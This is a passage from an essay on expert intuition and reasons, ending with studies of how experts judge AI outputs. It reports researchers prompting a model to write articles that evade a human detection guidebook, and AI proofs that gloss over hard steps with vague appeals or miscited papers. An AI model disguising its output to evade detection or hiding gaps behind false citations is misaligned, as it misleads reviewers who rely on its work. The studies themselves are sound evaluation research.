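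The reply works less well when a person had several reasons. Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it *for* that reason. Suppose an infielder wants to get the runner out and also wants to impress a scout in the stands. He may say that he threw to get the runner out, even though he wouldn't have thrown if the scout hadn't been there. His explanation would then be misleading because it leaves out what moved him to throw. Davidson concluded that a reason for which someone acts must also be a cause of the action. We can agree that a person can be wrong about which of her reasons she acted on without accepting his whole theory.

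A shopper who says she chose the right-hand pair for its finer knit raises a similar problem. The pairs were identical, but she may sincerely have thought one was finer. We can't tell from her answer whether it looked finer to her before she preferred it, or only once she had to explain her preference.

### From actions to verdicts

An intuitive verdict doesn't have a purpose in the way a throw does. The programmer did not conclude that the patch was wrong *in order to* achieve something, and if she had, her colleagues would have reason to ignore her. When they ask why she thinks it's wrong, they are asking for her evidence, not her aim.

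Part of Anscombe's reply still applies. The programmer should answer the question by looking at the patch rather than into her own mind. Evans made the same point about belief in general. If someone asks whether you think there will be another world war, you answer by considering the state of the world. When the programmer says that the patch resends requests without checking whether the first one went through, she is talking about code, and psychologists have no special reason to doubt her.

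If Knoblauch was not trying to get the runner out when he threw, he cannot give the throw that purpose by thinking of it later. The programmer, however, can find new reasons for her verdict for as long as she holds it. Suppose she notices the missing check an hour after she first felt uneasy about the patch. She can then honestly say that the missing check is why she thinks the patch is wrong, although it may not be why she *first* thought so.

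It would be different if she said, "I saw straight away that the check was missing." That is a claim about her past, and she could easily be wrong about it in the way Nisbett and Wilson describe. She might remember noticing the missing check because it now seems the obvious thing to have noticed. Anscombe's reply therefore applies to the reasons the programmer has now, but not to her account of how she came to doubt the patch.

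### Good reasons that did not produce the verdict

A reason *explains* a verdict if the person reached the verdict because of it, and *justifies* the verdict if it counts in favour of the verdict being right. "The bump is convex" justifies calling a chick male because convex bumps usually go with males. Sexers who disagreed about a bird could check by cutting it open and looking at its sex organs. The reason would justify the verdict just as well if it turned out that Carlson had been responding to something else for 50 years.

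The shape of the bump presumably both justified and explained the verdicts of the novices who read the instructions. It certainly justifies Carlson's verdict, but only probably explains it. The position of the stockings explains the shoppers' verdict to some extent but does not justify it.

Birdwatchers take this difference seriously. With practice they can identify a bird from its overall look, which they call its "jizz", without being able to say what the look consists of. Horsey reports that these identifications are reliable, but that birdwatchers generally want objective confirmation as well. He describes a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognized. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The missing tail explained why the bird looked unusual, but it was no reason to think the bird was rare.

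The distinction also affects what an engineer needs from an interview with an expert. Understanding the expert's mind requires finding the rules she actually follows, but for building a useful program or teaching a beginner, a rule only has to give the right answers often enough. The instructions for sexing chicks, for example, would be useful even if no professional had ever relied on the shape of the bump.

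Dreyfus and Dreyfus worry about institutions insisting that experts give reasons. They imagine a ballistics expert who testifies that he has seen thousands of bullets and the guns that fired them, and has no doubt that this bullet came from this gun. The opposing lawyer would ridicule him, so he has to talk about individual marks on the bullet and connect them to the gun by rules and principles. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that "in this he is no expert". They think courts therefore ignore some wise and honest witnesses and favour people who are good at constructing arguments.

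They are right that a witness can learn to sound scientific. But the court is trying to find out whether the bullet came from this gun, not how the witness became convinced of it. The marks bear on that question even if they played no part in convincing him, and the other side can examine them and say why they do not match. If his argument is persuasive but bad, the other side has a reason to call its own expert.

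The brothers would rather the jury judged the witness by his record and good judgment. That would be reasonable if he had a record of being right, but having seen thousands of bullets doesn't show that he judged them correctly. The chick sexers could show how often they were right. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid them a cent for every chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for every mistake.

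## How an expert's intuition can be questioned and corrected

A hatchery can tell from a chick sexer's record how far to trust her, but not whether she is wrong about a particular bird. An expert's record is equally unhelpful when she wants to question one of her own intuitions. In *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers suggested a way to do this, which discussions of Hubert's debate with McDowell often leave out. They wrote that when time permits and the outcome matters, an expert deliberates before acting by "critically reflecting on one's intuitions". They called this deliberative rationality.

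Dreyfus and his brother contrasted deliberative rationality with calculation, which means working out what to do from rules and separate features, as a novice does. A programmer who senses that a patch is wrong could calculate by going through it with a checklist. If she used deliberative rationality, she would start from her sense that it is wrong and ask whether she is looking at it in the right way. In *Peripheral Vision*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (2005) apply the idea to medicine. They say that experts deliberate to improve their intuition, not to replace it, and that the best way to avoid mistakes is to take responsibility for them rather than rely on foolproof rules.

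### Trying another perspective

Rousse and Dreyfus now prefer the name *perspectival deliberation*, and they describe two forms of it. In one, two perspectives occur to the expert and she has to choose between them. The programmer might see the patch as something that would charge people twice, but also as a fix for lost payments. She can imagine the results of accepting it or holding it back, weigh the risk and urgency of each, and ask someone more experienced.

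At other times only one perspective occurs to the expert, but a seemingly unimportant detail makes her uneasy because similar details have mattered before. She can then deliberately focus on that detail and see whether the whole situation starts to look different. A chess player who does this may discover her opponent's plan. The Dreyfus brothers recommended this technique to guard against *tunnel vision*, which is sticking to one perspective when another would make better sense of recent events.

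An expert's perspective can also change without deliberation, in the reflexive reorientation that Rousse and Dreyfus illustrated with the outfielder. Their medical example is a nurse who expects a patient to respond to treatment in a certain way. When he doesn't, other signs stand out to her and she acts on them. The situation changes her perspective, whereas in perspectival deliberation she looks for a new one.

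Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is the Mann Gulch fire, in Montana in August 1949. Wagner Dodge was the foreman of a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas. The fire had looked small, but suddenly it was 200 yards away and coming towards them with flames 30 feet high. Dodge ordered the men to turn round and head for the ridge, where there was less to burn. To get there, they had to push through grass two and a half feet tall. To someone trying to reach the ridge, the grass was only an obstacle, though Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that it made Dodge vaguely uneasy.

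As the fire gained on the men, Dodge lost confidence in the plan and began to attend to the grass. Then he saw it as something he could use. He told the men to drop their tools, and he set fire to the grass around them. He ordered everyone to lie down where it had burned, but they thought he had cracked. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived. Thirteen of the others died and two escaped.

Nobody knows whether this is what went on in Dodge's mind. Rousse and Dreyfus worked from published accounts of the fire, and they only propose that he felt uneasy and shifted his attention. With the flames so close, he could just as well have reoriented by reflex. But the story shows why it matters whether an expert can give reasons. If Dodge had had ten seconds to explain that the main fire could not burn the same grass again, his men could have judged the order by his reason instead of by how sane he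 seemed.

Experts also calculate when no suitable perspective occurs to them. Rousse and Dreyfus mention pedestrians from countries that drive on the right, who have to keep reminding themselves in England which way the traffic comes. This example is hard to reconcile with the claim that deliberation improves intuition rather than replacing it. The visitor's intuition is to look left, and until she has had more practice, she should ignore it and follow the instruction painted on the road to look right.

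### The exchange with Gobet

The 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Expertise* centred on deliberative rationality. Gobet had written that the Dreyfus brothers deny that experts search ahead or analyse. He had also said that historians would one day have to explain how a theory so contrary to the evidence and to common sense had become so influential.

Dreyfus and Rousse called this a caricature. They pointed out that *Mind over Machine* has a section on deliberative rationality, which describes a chess master who "puts calculation in the service of intuition". He works through a sequence of moves and then judges the resulting position intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus had also discussed de Groot's research approvingly in 1982, though Gobet had accused the Dreyfus brothers of ignoring his work.

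Gobet replied that the 1982 paper made it even stranger that the Dreyfus brothers left de Groot out of their 1986 book. He also quoted the start of the book's section on deliberative rationality, where they warn that conscious calculation makes an expert regress to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent performer. He thought the brothers had contradicted themselves about whether experts calculate in abnormal situations, and said he had reported the claim that best fitted the rest of the book.

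Gobet's summary was wrong, because a master who works through a sequence of moves is searching ahead. But the passages he quotes do conflict with each other. The 2021 chapter resolves most of this conflict by distinguishing calculation that replaces a missing perspective from deliberation that starts with a perspective and tries to improve it. The two sides still disagree about how much searching contributes. The Dreyfus brothers wrote that the quality of a move depends "surprisingly little" on anything beyond intuition, but the evidence that grandmasters make more mistakes in rapid games counts against that.

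In his 1982 paper, Stuart Dreyfus also observed that a chess player can look ahead because an imagined position is as complete as the one on the board, and so makes as much intuitive sense. He warned against assuming that experts in other fields can do the same. The programmer is closer to the chess player than to the nurse, because she can write out what the program will do if the card company's answer arrives late and see whether the customer pays twice.

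### Whether this kind of reflection needs concepts

To deliberate in the way Rousse and Dreyfus describe, Dodge had to pick out the grass and keep it in mind while he asked whether it mattered. He also had to consider that the plan to reach the ridge might fail. "We won't reach the ridge" is a judgment, so this kind of reflection requires concepts. Hubert Dreyfus could accept that, since he never denied that deliberation is conceptual.

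It is harder to say whether the *intuition* must also have been conceptual before the expert began to reflect on it. A defender of Dreyfus could compare the expert to someone who moves a lamp to see a painting better. She decides where to put the lamp, and may have reasons for her choice, but she doesn't reason her way to what she then sees. Similarly, the programmer decides which lines to look at again, and a new perspective either occurs to her or doesn't. Rousse and Dreyfus's wording fits this comparison well.

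The comparison works for following up an uneasy feeling, but less well for choosing between two perspectives. If the programmer could only look again, she would have to go with whichever perspective felt more compelling. But Rousse and Dreyfus allow her to take advice, and an adviser might tell her that the card company discards repeated requests. This fact counts against seeing the patch as a way of charging people twice. She can use it only if her way of seeing the patch is open to correction by facts.

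This still doesn't prove that her intuition was conceptual when she had it, since it might conflict with a fact just as a map can conflict with a sentence. Deliberative rationality requires only that the expert can put enough of her intuition into words, or point to enough of what prompted it, to compare it with the facts.

### Prejudices that the expert doesn't notice

An expert who relies on unease to find her mistakes will miss those she feels comfortable with. This is one reason to take seriously an objection by Evan Selinger and Robert Crease. In *Dreyfus on expertise* (2002), they credit Dreyfus with showing that experts' authority doesn't come only from their social connections. But they think he assumes that people lose their prejudices, ideologies and hidden agendas as they become experts. They say his readers would learn how society can endanger experts but would never imagine the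 reverse. The Dreyfus brothers' example of the ballistics witness fits this description, because the brothers worry that the court will ignore him, not that he might send an innocent person to prison.

Rousse and Dreyfus have an example that could serve as a reply, although they don't use it as one. They count sitting on a train as an everyday skill. Some men have grown up sitting with their legs wide apart and do so without thinking, even when this takes up other people's space. Now that other passengers object, men who care about the criticism think about where to sit and what to do with their limbs. The Dreyfus model can therefore allow that a fluent skill may contain a bias and that other people can correct that bias. An expert must have learned from how things turn out, but no stage of the model requires her to become impartial.

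Even given this reply, though, the objection is partly right. The men felt no unease to follow up until someone complained. Experts also can't learn from outcomes that their prejudice prevents. A programmer who distrusts code by AI systems, and rejects it whenever she can, will rarely find out which of the rejected patches would have worked. She needs colleagues who disagree with her and can give better reasons than that the patch looks fine to them. Dreyfus's account allows for such colleagues, but he says little about them.

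### Holding an absorbed person to account

Janna van Grunsven worries instead that Dreyfus cannot explain why people are responsible for what they do while absorbed. She reports in *Two Forms of Deliberation* that he saw the problem himself. If Sartre knocked down a pedestrian while running after his streetcar, we would blame Sartre and not the streetcar, even if no "I" was present as he ran. Dreyfus again appealed to a person's ability to break out of absorption, and held Sartre responsible for not doing so.

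Van Grunsven asks how he could have broken out. If there is no "I", and solicitations move him directly, nothing seems left to resist them. She prefers McDowell's account of practical wisdom, on which a person's understanding of how to live shapes what she notices. If a kind woman stops to help someone and misses the start of a film, she doesn't have to fight off her wish to see it. McDowell says the other person's need *silences* the attraction of the film, so that in these circumstances it gives her no reason at all to leave.

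Dreyfus could have said more by comparing Sartre to a careless driver. A driver who fails to notice a child in the road cannot excuse himself by saying he wasn't deliberating. We blame him because he could have been driving in a way that would have let him notice. Sartre, too, could have been running in a way that would have made him swerve at the sight of a pedestrian. Reflexive reorientation explains how he could swerve without an "I" deciding to.

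But a dog can also swerve round a pedestrian, and nobody holds dogs responsible the way they hold people responsible. Unlike a dog, Sartre can accept afterwards that catching a streetcar was no reason to run so recklessly, and so run more carefully in future. Dreyfus can therefore explain responsibility if he accepts that reasons can change absorbed action over time. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that a wise person's actions are "not in the space of reasons at all".

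The programmer is easier to hold to account than the runner. She may be unable to stop the patch from looking wrong to her, but she decides whether to reject it, and she has time to think first.

### Whether skill and judgment can inform each other

Thornton (2010), in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, raises the problem for medicine. He starts from observations of anaesthetists at work by Andrew Smith, Catherine Pope and colleagues. During one routine operation, an anaesthetist adjusted the oxygen, read and wrote in the notes, and watched the monitor and the patient's head. Much of this looks like absorbed coping. But anaesthetists may also have to judge which of two conflicting guidelines to follow. Their skill also depends to a surprising degree on where they work. A consultant of 15 years' standing said a change of working environment had made him feel like a fish out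 of water.

Thornton says that Dreyfus divides expert work into mindless skill and conceptual judgment, which takes over when the skill breaks down. Thornton finds it strange that concepts should appear at that point if the skilful recognition beforehand involved none. And if an anaesthetist's coping expresses no understanding of the concepts in a guideline, it is hard to see how the guideline could improve his coping, or how he could recognise through his coping that the guideline doesn't suit a particular patient. Thornton recommends McDowell's alternative, on which a skilled response can be tied to one situation and still be conceptual, just as the thought "that cat" is conceptual even though it depends on a particular cat that the thinker can see.

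O'Connor similarly asks why, if experts have stopped using the rules, they go back to them when something goes wrong. Dreyfus has a good answer to this one. Someone who knows a town by heart may get out a map when her usual road is closed, but that doesn't mean she was using the map before.

His best answer to Thornton is that skill and judgment do inform each other, and that this requires training rather than shared concepts. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a good example. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them about particular incidents and drew up a list of signs of infection. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were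 the opposite of the signs in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings at a second hospital, then used them to train new nurses.

Dreyfus could say that the interviewers translated the nurses' skill into concepts, and that the new nurses turned the concepts back into skill by practising. That is plausible for a process that takes months, but less so when a single fact immediately changes what an expert does. Rousse and Dreyfus describe a cook who learns about a guest's dietary restrictions and at once starts to see different ingredients as relevant. They treat this as a seamless change of perspective, but the cook sees things differently because of something she has been told and understood, like the radiologist who knows that her patient is a gymnast. Thornton's objection seems right about such cases.

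### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

All these replies assume that the expert's intuition is worth improving. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when it is. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgment goes wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and others who use it well. They were surprised by how much they agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition can develop only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander may have learned to recognize it. Public information that predicts how a stock will do is unlikely to exist, because the price would already reflect it, so a trader's intuition about the stock deserves less trust.

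Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His intuitions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. On the Dreyfus model, these successes would have strengthened his perspective.

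An intuition that comes from skill also feels no different from one that doesn't. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he had come to know each of them. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate. Many professionals are skilled at only part of their job and find it hard to tell where that part ends. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud.

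Kahneman and Klein agree that real experts can often tell when something about a case is odd, which supports one part of deliberative rationality. But they think people are much worse at telling whether their own judgment is sound. This weakens another part, because Rousse and Dreyfus's expert considers her confidence in each perspective when she chooses between them, and confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound.

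Experts are also less consistent than they think. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported a study in which 29 clinicians judged, from personality tests, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then compared the models with the clinicians on new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, probably because a clinician may judge the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same result. One way to check an expert is therefore to show her an old case again without telling her and see whether she reaches the same verdict.

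### When a familiar idea hides a better one

Even an expert with excellent training may be unable to try another perspective when she wants to. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) summarize their chess experiments on the *Einstellung* (German for "mental set") effect, in which a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. They asked strong players to find the quickest win in a position that contained two. One was a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. All good players know this pattern, but it took five moves. The other win was less familiar and took only three.

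All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said that they were looking for something shorter. The researchers then showed those who had failed to find it a second version, in which a black bishop stood on a different square and prevented the smothered mate. Weaker players saw only this second version. The percentages who found the three-move win were:

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
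|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

The familiar idea reduced International Masters to about the level of players three standard deviations below them, who would almost never beat them in a game.

The researchers also recorded the eye movements of other Candidate Masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. This is evidence against relying on reflection alone to correct an intuition, because the players sincerely tried to see the position differently and didn't notice that they were failing.

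The Candidate Masters' oversight is also a problem for McDowell's idea of silencing. He holds that when a wise person feels no pull from some consideration, this is because it is no reason in her situation. But the Candidate Masters felt no pull from the three-move win, even though it was on the board. Someone who isn't tempted by an alternative can't tell from that alone whether she has good reason to disregard it or has missed it.

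The effect has limits. The smothered mate does win, so in a real game these players would have lost nothing by choosing it. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and gradually stopped looking at it. When it was good but not the best, some still found the better one. According to a post on the Cambridge Blog, an expert's first option is typically the best. Fixation is therefore most likely to matter when the first idea is good enough to seem worth keeping.

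Double charging is an idea of this kind. It is a sensible worry in a program that resends payment requests, but it could keep the programmer from noticing that thousands of repeated requests might overload the system. The chess players found the shorter win once the researchers had made the familiar one impossible. The programmer's colleague can similarly help her set that worry aside by asking, "Suppose nobody could be charged twice. Would you still reject it?"

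### Ways to challenge a verdict

The colleague has several other ways to challenge her. Some of them bear on whether the patch is wrong, and some only on how far to trust her:

- *Her record.* He can point out how often she has rejected patches that turned out to be fine. Like a good record, this addresses only the person.
- *An unfamiliar case.* He can point out that she has never worked with this card company before. This also addresses only the person. It is a reason to doubt that her skill extends to this patch, but not a reason to think that the patch is right.
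- *A rival perspective.* He can ask her to look at the patch as someone who has to deal with customers' lost payments. Or he can borrow Klein's *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. He might ask her to imagine that rejecting the patch was the disaster. This addresses the verdict only if she then notices something that bears on whether the patch is wrong.
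- *A counterexample.* If she says that a program should never resend a request without checking what happened to the first one, he can show her a program that does so harmlessly. This addresses the verdict by undermining her reason for it, though the patch may still be wrong for some other reason.
- *A named feature.* He can point to the unique payment numbers. This addresses the verdict directly, and anyone who understands the payment system can check it without knowing anything about her.

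## Expert verdicts on AI outputs

The programmer learned to read code written by people. A patch by an AI system may look much like that code and still fail in ways she has rarely seen, so her skill at spotting faults may not transfer. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) extends the Dreyfus model to people in her position. Rousse co-wrote the six-stage version of the model with Stuart Dreyfus, and Scapini works at Anchorsite AI.

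### Supervising work one could not have done

On the Dreyfus model, people climb to expertise one rung at a time. Rousse and Scapini compare generative AI to an elevator, because it lets a beginner turn out work that looks like an expert's without the climb. Somebody then has to decide whether the work is any good, and that person often could not have produced it. They distinguish three abilities:

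- *Intuition* is knowing one's way around a field, so that typical situations make sense and a perspective on them occurs without deliberation. It includes an immediate sense that something has started to go wrong.
- *Judgment* is reflective thought about the particular case. Someone with good judgment can tell that things are going wrong and also grasp why. She respects the standards of her field and knows when to depart from them.
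- *Discernment* is the part of judgment that evaluates. It tells good work from passable work, and what really suits a situation from what merely follows procedure.

People handle familiar situations by intuition, but they need judgment and discernment when a situation is new, the stakes are high or they are evaluating someone else's work. Rousse and Scapini hold that AI output clearly calls for judgment and discernment. An expert's intuition grew out of the typical situations in her field, and generative AI has changed which situations are typical.

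This brings the Dreyfus model somewhat closer to McDowell's view. If judgment includes grasping why something is wrong, a supervisor who only has a bad feeling about a patch has not yet judged it. But Rousse and Scapini also hold that an explanation can only approximate the intuition behind it, which is much closer to Dreyfus's view.

Their main case is "Maya", an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data display program she had never used. She pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it didn't work. She did better after she started asking for the steps instead of the finished code, and after a controller in Mexico City showed her how he organized his data. She still doesn't understand the code as a trained programmer would, but she checks its results against her Excel reports and the company's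 accounts. She says she catches errors this way, such as a figure for the whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days.

One success can show that people are able to supervise code they could not have written, but not how well they usually do it. The case comes from a consulting job that one of the two authors led, and they describe an error Maya caught without saying how many she missed. The case also supports intuition less than they suggest, because a new clerk with the right spreadsheet could compare a new total with an old one without any special feel for restaurant accounts. Maya's experience would matter more if she had no old figure to compare and simply thought Tuesday's takings looked too high for a Tuesday.

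In another of their cases, a construction manager watched an AI system draft a reply about a coordination problem and objected, "That's not my voice." He may well have been right, which would be a reason for him not to sign the reply, but not a reason to think its advice was bad.

To assess such verdicts, researchers need an independent way to establish whether the output was right. Some studies had an answer key, which gives each expert a track record. In others, a test settled the matter, or someone found a reason that other people could check.

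### Detecting text written by AI

The best track record comes from people who judged whether an AI system had written an article. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers on five rounds of 60 non-fiction articles. Half of each round came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI model wrote the other half from the same titles. Readers gave a verdict, rated their confidence, marked the passages that indicated who or what had written the article, and explained their reasoning in a paragraph.

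Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing did about as well as chance at telling AI articles from human ones. In the first round, they identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled 4% of the human ones. Over all five rounds, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles, though nobody had trained them or told them which verdicts were mistaken. The two groups differed much less in confidence, which averaged 4.4 out of 5 for the experienced readers and 4.0 for the others.

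The study also happened to test the claim that AI changes the situations from which people learned their intuitions. OpenAI released a new model, o1-Pro, during the experiments, and the researchers used it for the last two rounds. Four of the five experienced readers still caught at least 86% of the AI articles in both rounds. The fifth, Annotator 3, had caught at least 86% in every earlier round but caught 17% and then none in these two.

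Annotator 3's explanations show that they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Rousse and Scapini are therefore right that a new model can make an expert's intuition outdated, but it doesn't do this to every expert at once.

Russell and colleagues then asked the five readers to list their clues, and compiled the answers into a guidebook. For the last round, they gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that would evade a reader who followed it. The readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to detect AI articles. The best version caught 78% of AI articles overall but only 3% of those written to evade the guidebook.

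This result fits Dreyfus's view, since the experts evidently responded to more than they had listed. But they could describe some of the rest when they encountered it, such as the evasive articles' much heavier use of titles like "Dr." and "Prof." than in human writing. Their first list was incomplete, but someone might still be able to complete it. GPT-4o may also have applied the guidebook badly.

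The corrections in this study came from the answer key. Readers outside the study have no key, and no feature of an article proves who wrote it, so they must rely mostly on the experts' track record. That record covers models from 2024 and could be out of date for newer ones. The experts' explanations also made it possible to criticize their judgment rationally. A colleague who read Annotator 3's explanations could have pointed out that the new model uses slang too, which would have challenged the sensitivity behind a series of verdicts.

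### Verdicts that were too favourable

Experts can also overrate AI work. In an earlier study, researchers who work on language scored proposals for research projects, some by other researchers and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and preferred the AI's. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) assigned 43 researchers one proposal each to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. Another 58 experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

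The average scores out of 10 were:

| | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones at first and lower by the end, but with so few projects the final difference could be due to chance. The study does show that the early verdicts overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones.

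The correction came from a test, since nobody could know whether a method worked until someone had tried it. Several of the first reviewers had acknowledged this, praising an idea on condition that the experiments succeeded. But the later reviewers also raised problems such as heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with existing methods. A careful reader might have seen some of these problems in the proposal, so the test seems to have prompted experts to look for reasons that were already there.

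Something similar happens with code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers read short programs and judged whether the AI-written assertions in them were correct. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and were about equally confident either way. More experienced programmers did no better.

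In the hardest example, a program takes two lists and returns the numbers they share, each once. The faulty assertion recomputes the answer by keeping every number in the first list that is also in the second. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the program correctly returns a single 1. The assertion's answer has two 1s, so it reports an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realized it was wrong.

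Ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. One said that "the assert doesn't look right" and then worked through an example to check. In 18 of the 29 cases where programmers called an assertion wrong, they used an example on which it would fail, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an impression they already had. Checking an impression this way is close to what the Dreyfus brothers meant by deliberative rationality, and the correction came from a test that anyone could repeat.

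The researchers found intuition at work in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. This is weak evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' view, because the researchers counted as intuition any judgment that somebody did not reach systematically, including guesses by people who were stuck. Also, only one of the ten participants had much experience of writing assertions.

AI can also help people who approve something too easily. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that mathematicians had translated into a language that a computer proof checker can read. The team first reviewed all 50 translations, then had AI models audit them. The models found mistakes in 11. In 7 more cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The mathematicians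 checked these findings and fixed the problems. They did not have to take the findings on trust, because the models' output included reasons.

### Right answers marked wrong

The opposite mistake, judging a correct AI answer to be wrong, has become common as AI systems have improved. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of them right when it could search the web. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, and the researchers took these back to the experts. The experts' solutions turned out to contain subtle mistakes, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions.

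When two calculations disagree, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Astra's record was a good reason to look again, but an expert had to find the faulty step, and once she had, the record no longer mattered. However, if researchers only look again when the answers differ, they will miss the cases in which the expert and the AI made the same mistake.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 cases, from six sets of physics problems, in which an AI model's answer had been marked wrong. In 194 cases the problem or its official solution was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The model had made a mistake in 19, or about 6%.

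Of the 95 grading errors, 88 came from two sets of problems that a computer program marks by fixed rules. One problem asks for the tension in a rope tied round three balls, each of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the official answer was √6*P*/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the program gave the model no marks. This is a good example of the Dreyfus brothers' point that rules miss things experts see. But a physicist who sees that the answers match can also prove it in one line, so that judgment is open to rational assessment.

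A defective problem can mislead an expert more easily. One problem about the energy of a magnetic system didn't specify which of two spin conventions to use, and the resulting answers differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always uses one convention might feel sure that an answer in the other was wrong, but she would have a reason to reconsider as soon as somebody pointed out her assumption.

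In one of the genuine errors, which a student could check, the model correctly found the three numbers that a question asked it to add, but then added their reciprocals. For most of the problem sets, the physicists examined only questions on which the model had apparently failed every time. Their figures therefore provide a lot of evidence about verdicts of "wrong" but almost none about verdicts of "right".

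AI judges also object to correct work, though less often. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported 29 errors in proofs by an AI system, and two experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three cases, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive one and mistaken an omitted case for a gap.

### Refereeing AI proofs

A proof can't be checked against an answer key as a calculation can, so somebody must read it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the 39 resulting proofs. Two or three specialists read each proof without knowing which system had produced it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

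The editors asked referees to call an error minor rather than major only if they were so confident another specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. A referee making this judgment relies on her feel for the subject, since she hasn't seen the repair, but she has to apply that feel to a particular error that she can point out.

The referees kept finding AI proofs that treated the routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest one, saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. This could easily mislead a referee whose intuition comes from human papers. Mathematicians who take care over small steps have usually taken care over the large ones too, so she may have learned to relax when she sees such care. This is probably the clearest example of Rousse and Scapini's claim that AI changes the situations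 an expert has learned to read.

The referees' objections were specific enough for other people to use. Because different referees had often reported the same error, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) merged their reports into a list of 24 errors in 16 of the proofs and used it to test automatic checkers. The paper kept only proofs on which the referees had agreed, so we can't learn from the list who tends to be right when referees disagree.

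Reading a bad proof also takes an expert's time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how the scoring in the next round of First Proof, in October 2026, took this into account. An incorrect proof could score below zero, while a system that submitted nothing scored zero for correctness.

Referees make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how far people had checked ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, and finds that the support varied widely. For one result, other mathematicians had since proved a stronger theorem. For another, they had confirmed that a conjecture was false, as OpenAI said, but nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim. Sienicki and Sienicki want a public record in which people can correct errors in reviews as well as in proofs, which only makes sense if reviewers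 support their verdicts with reasons that others can check.

### What a flag is worth

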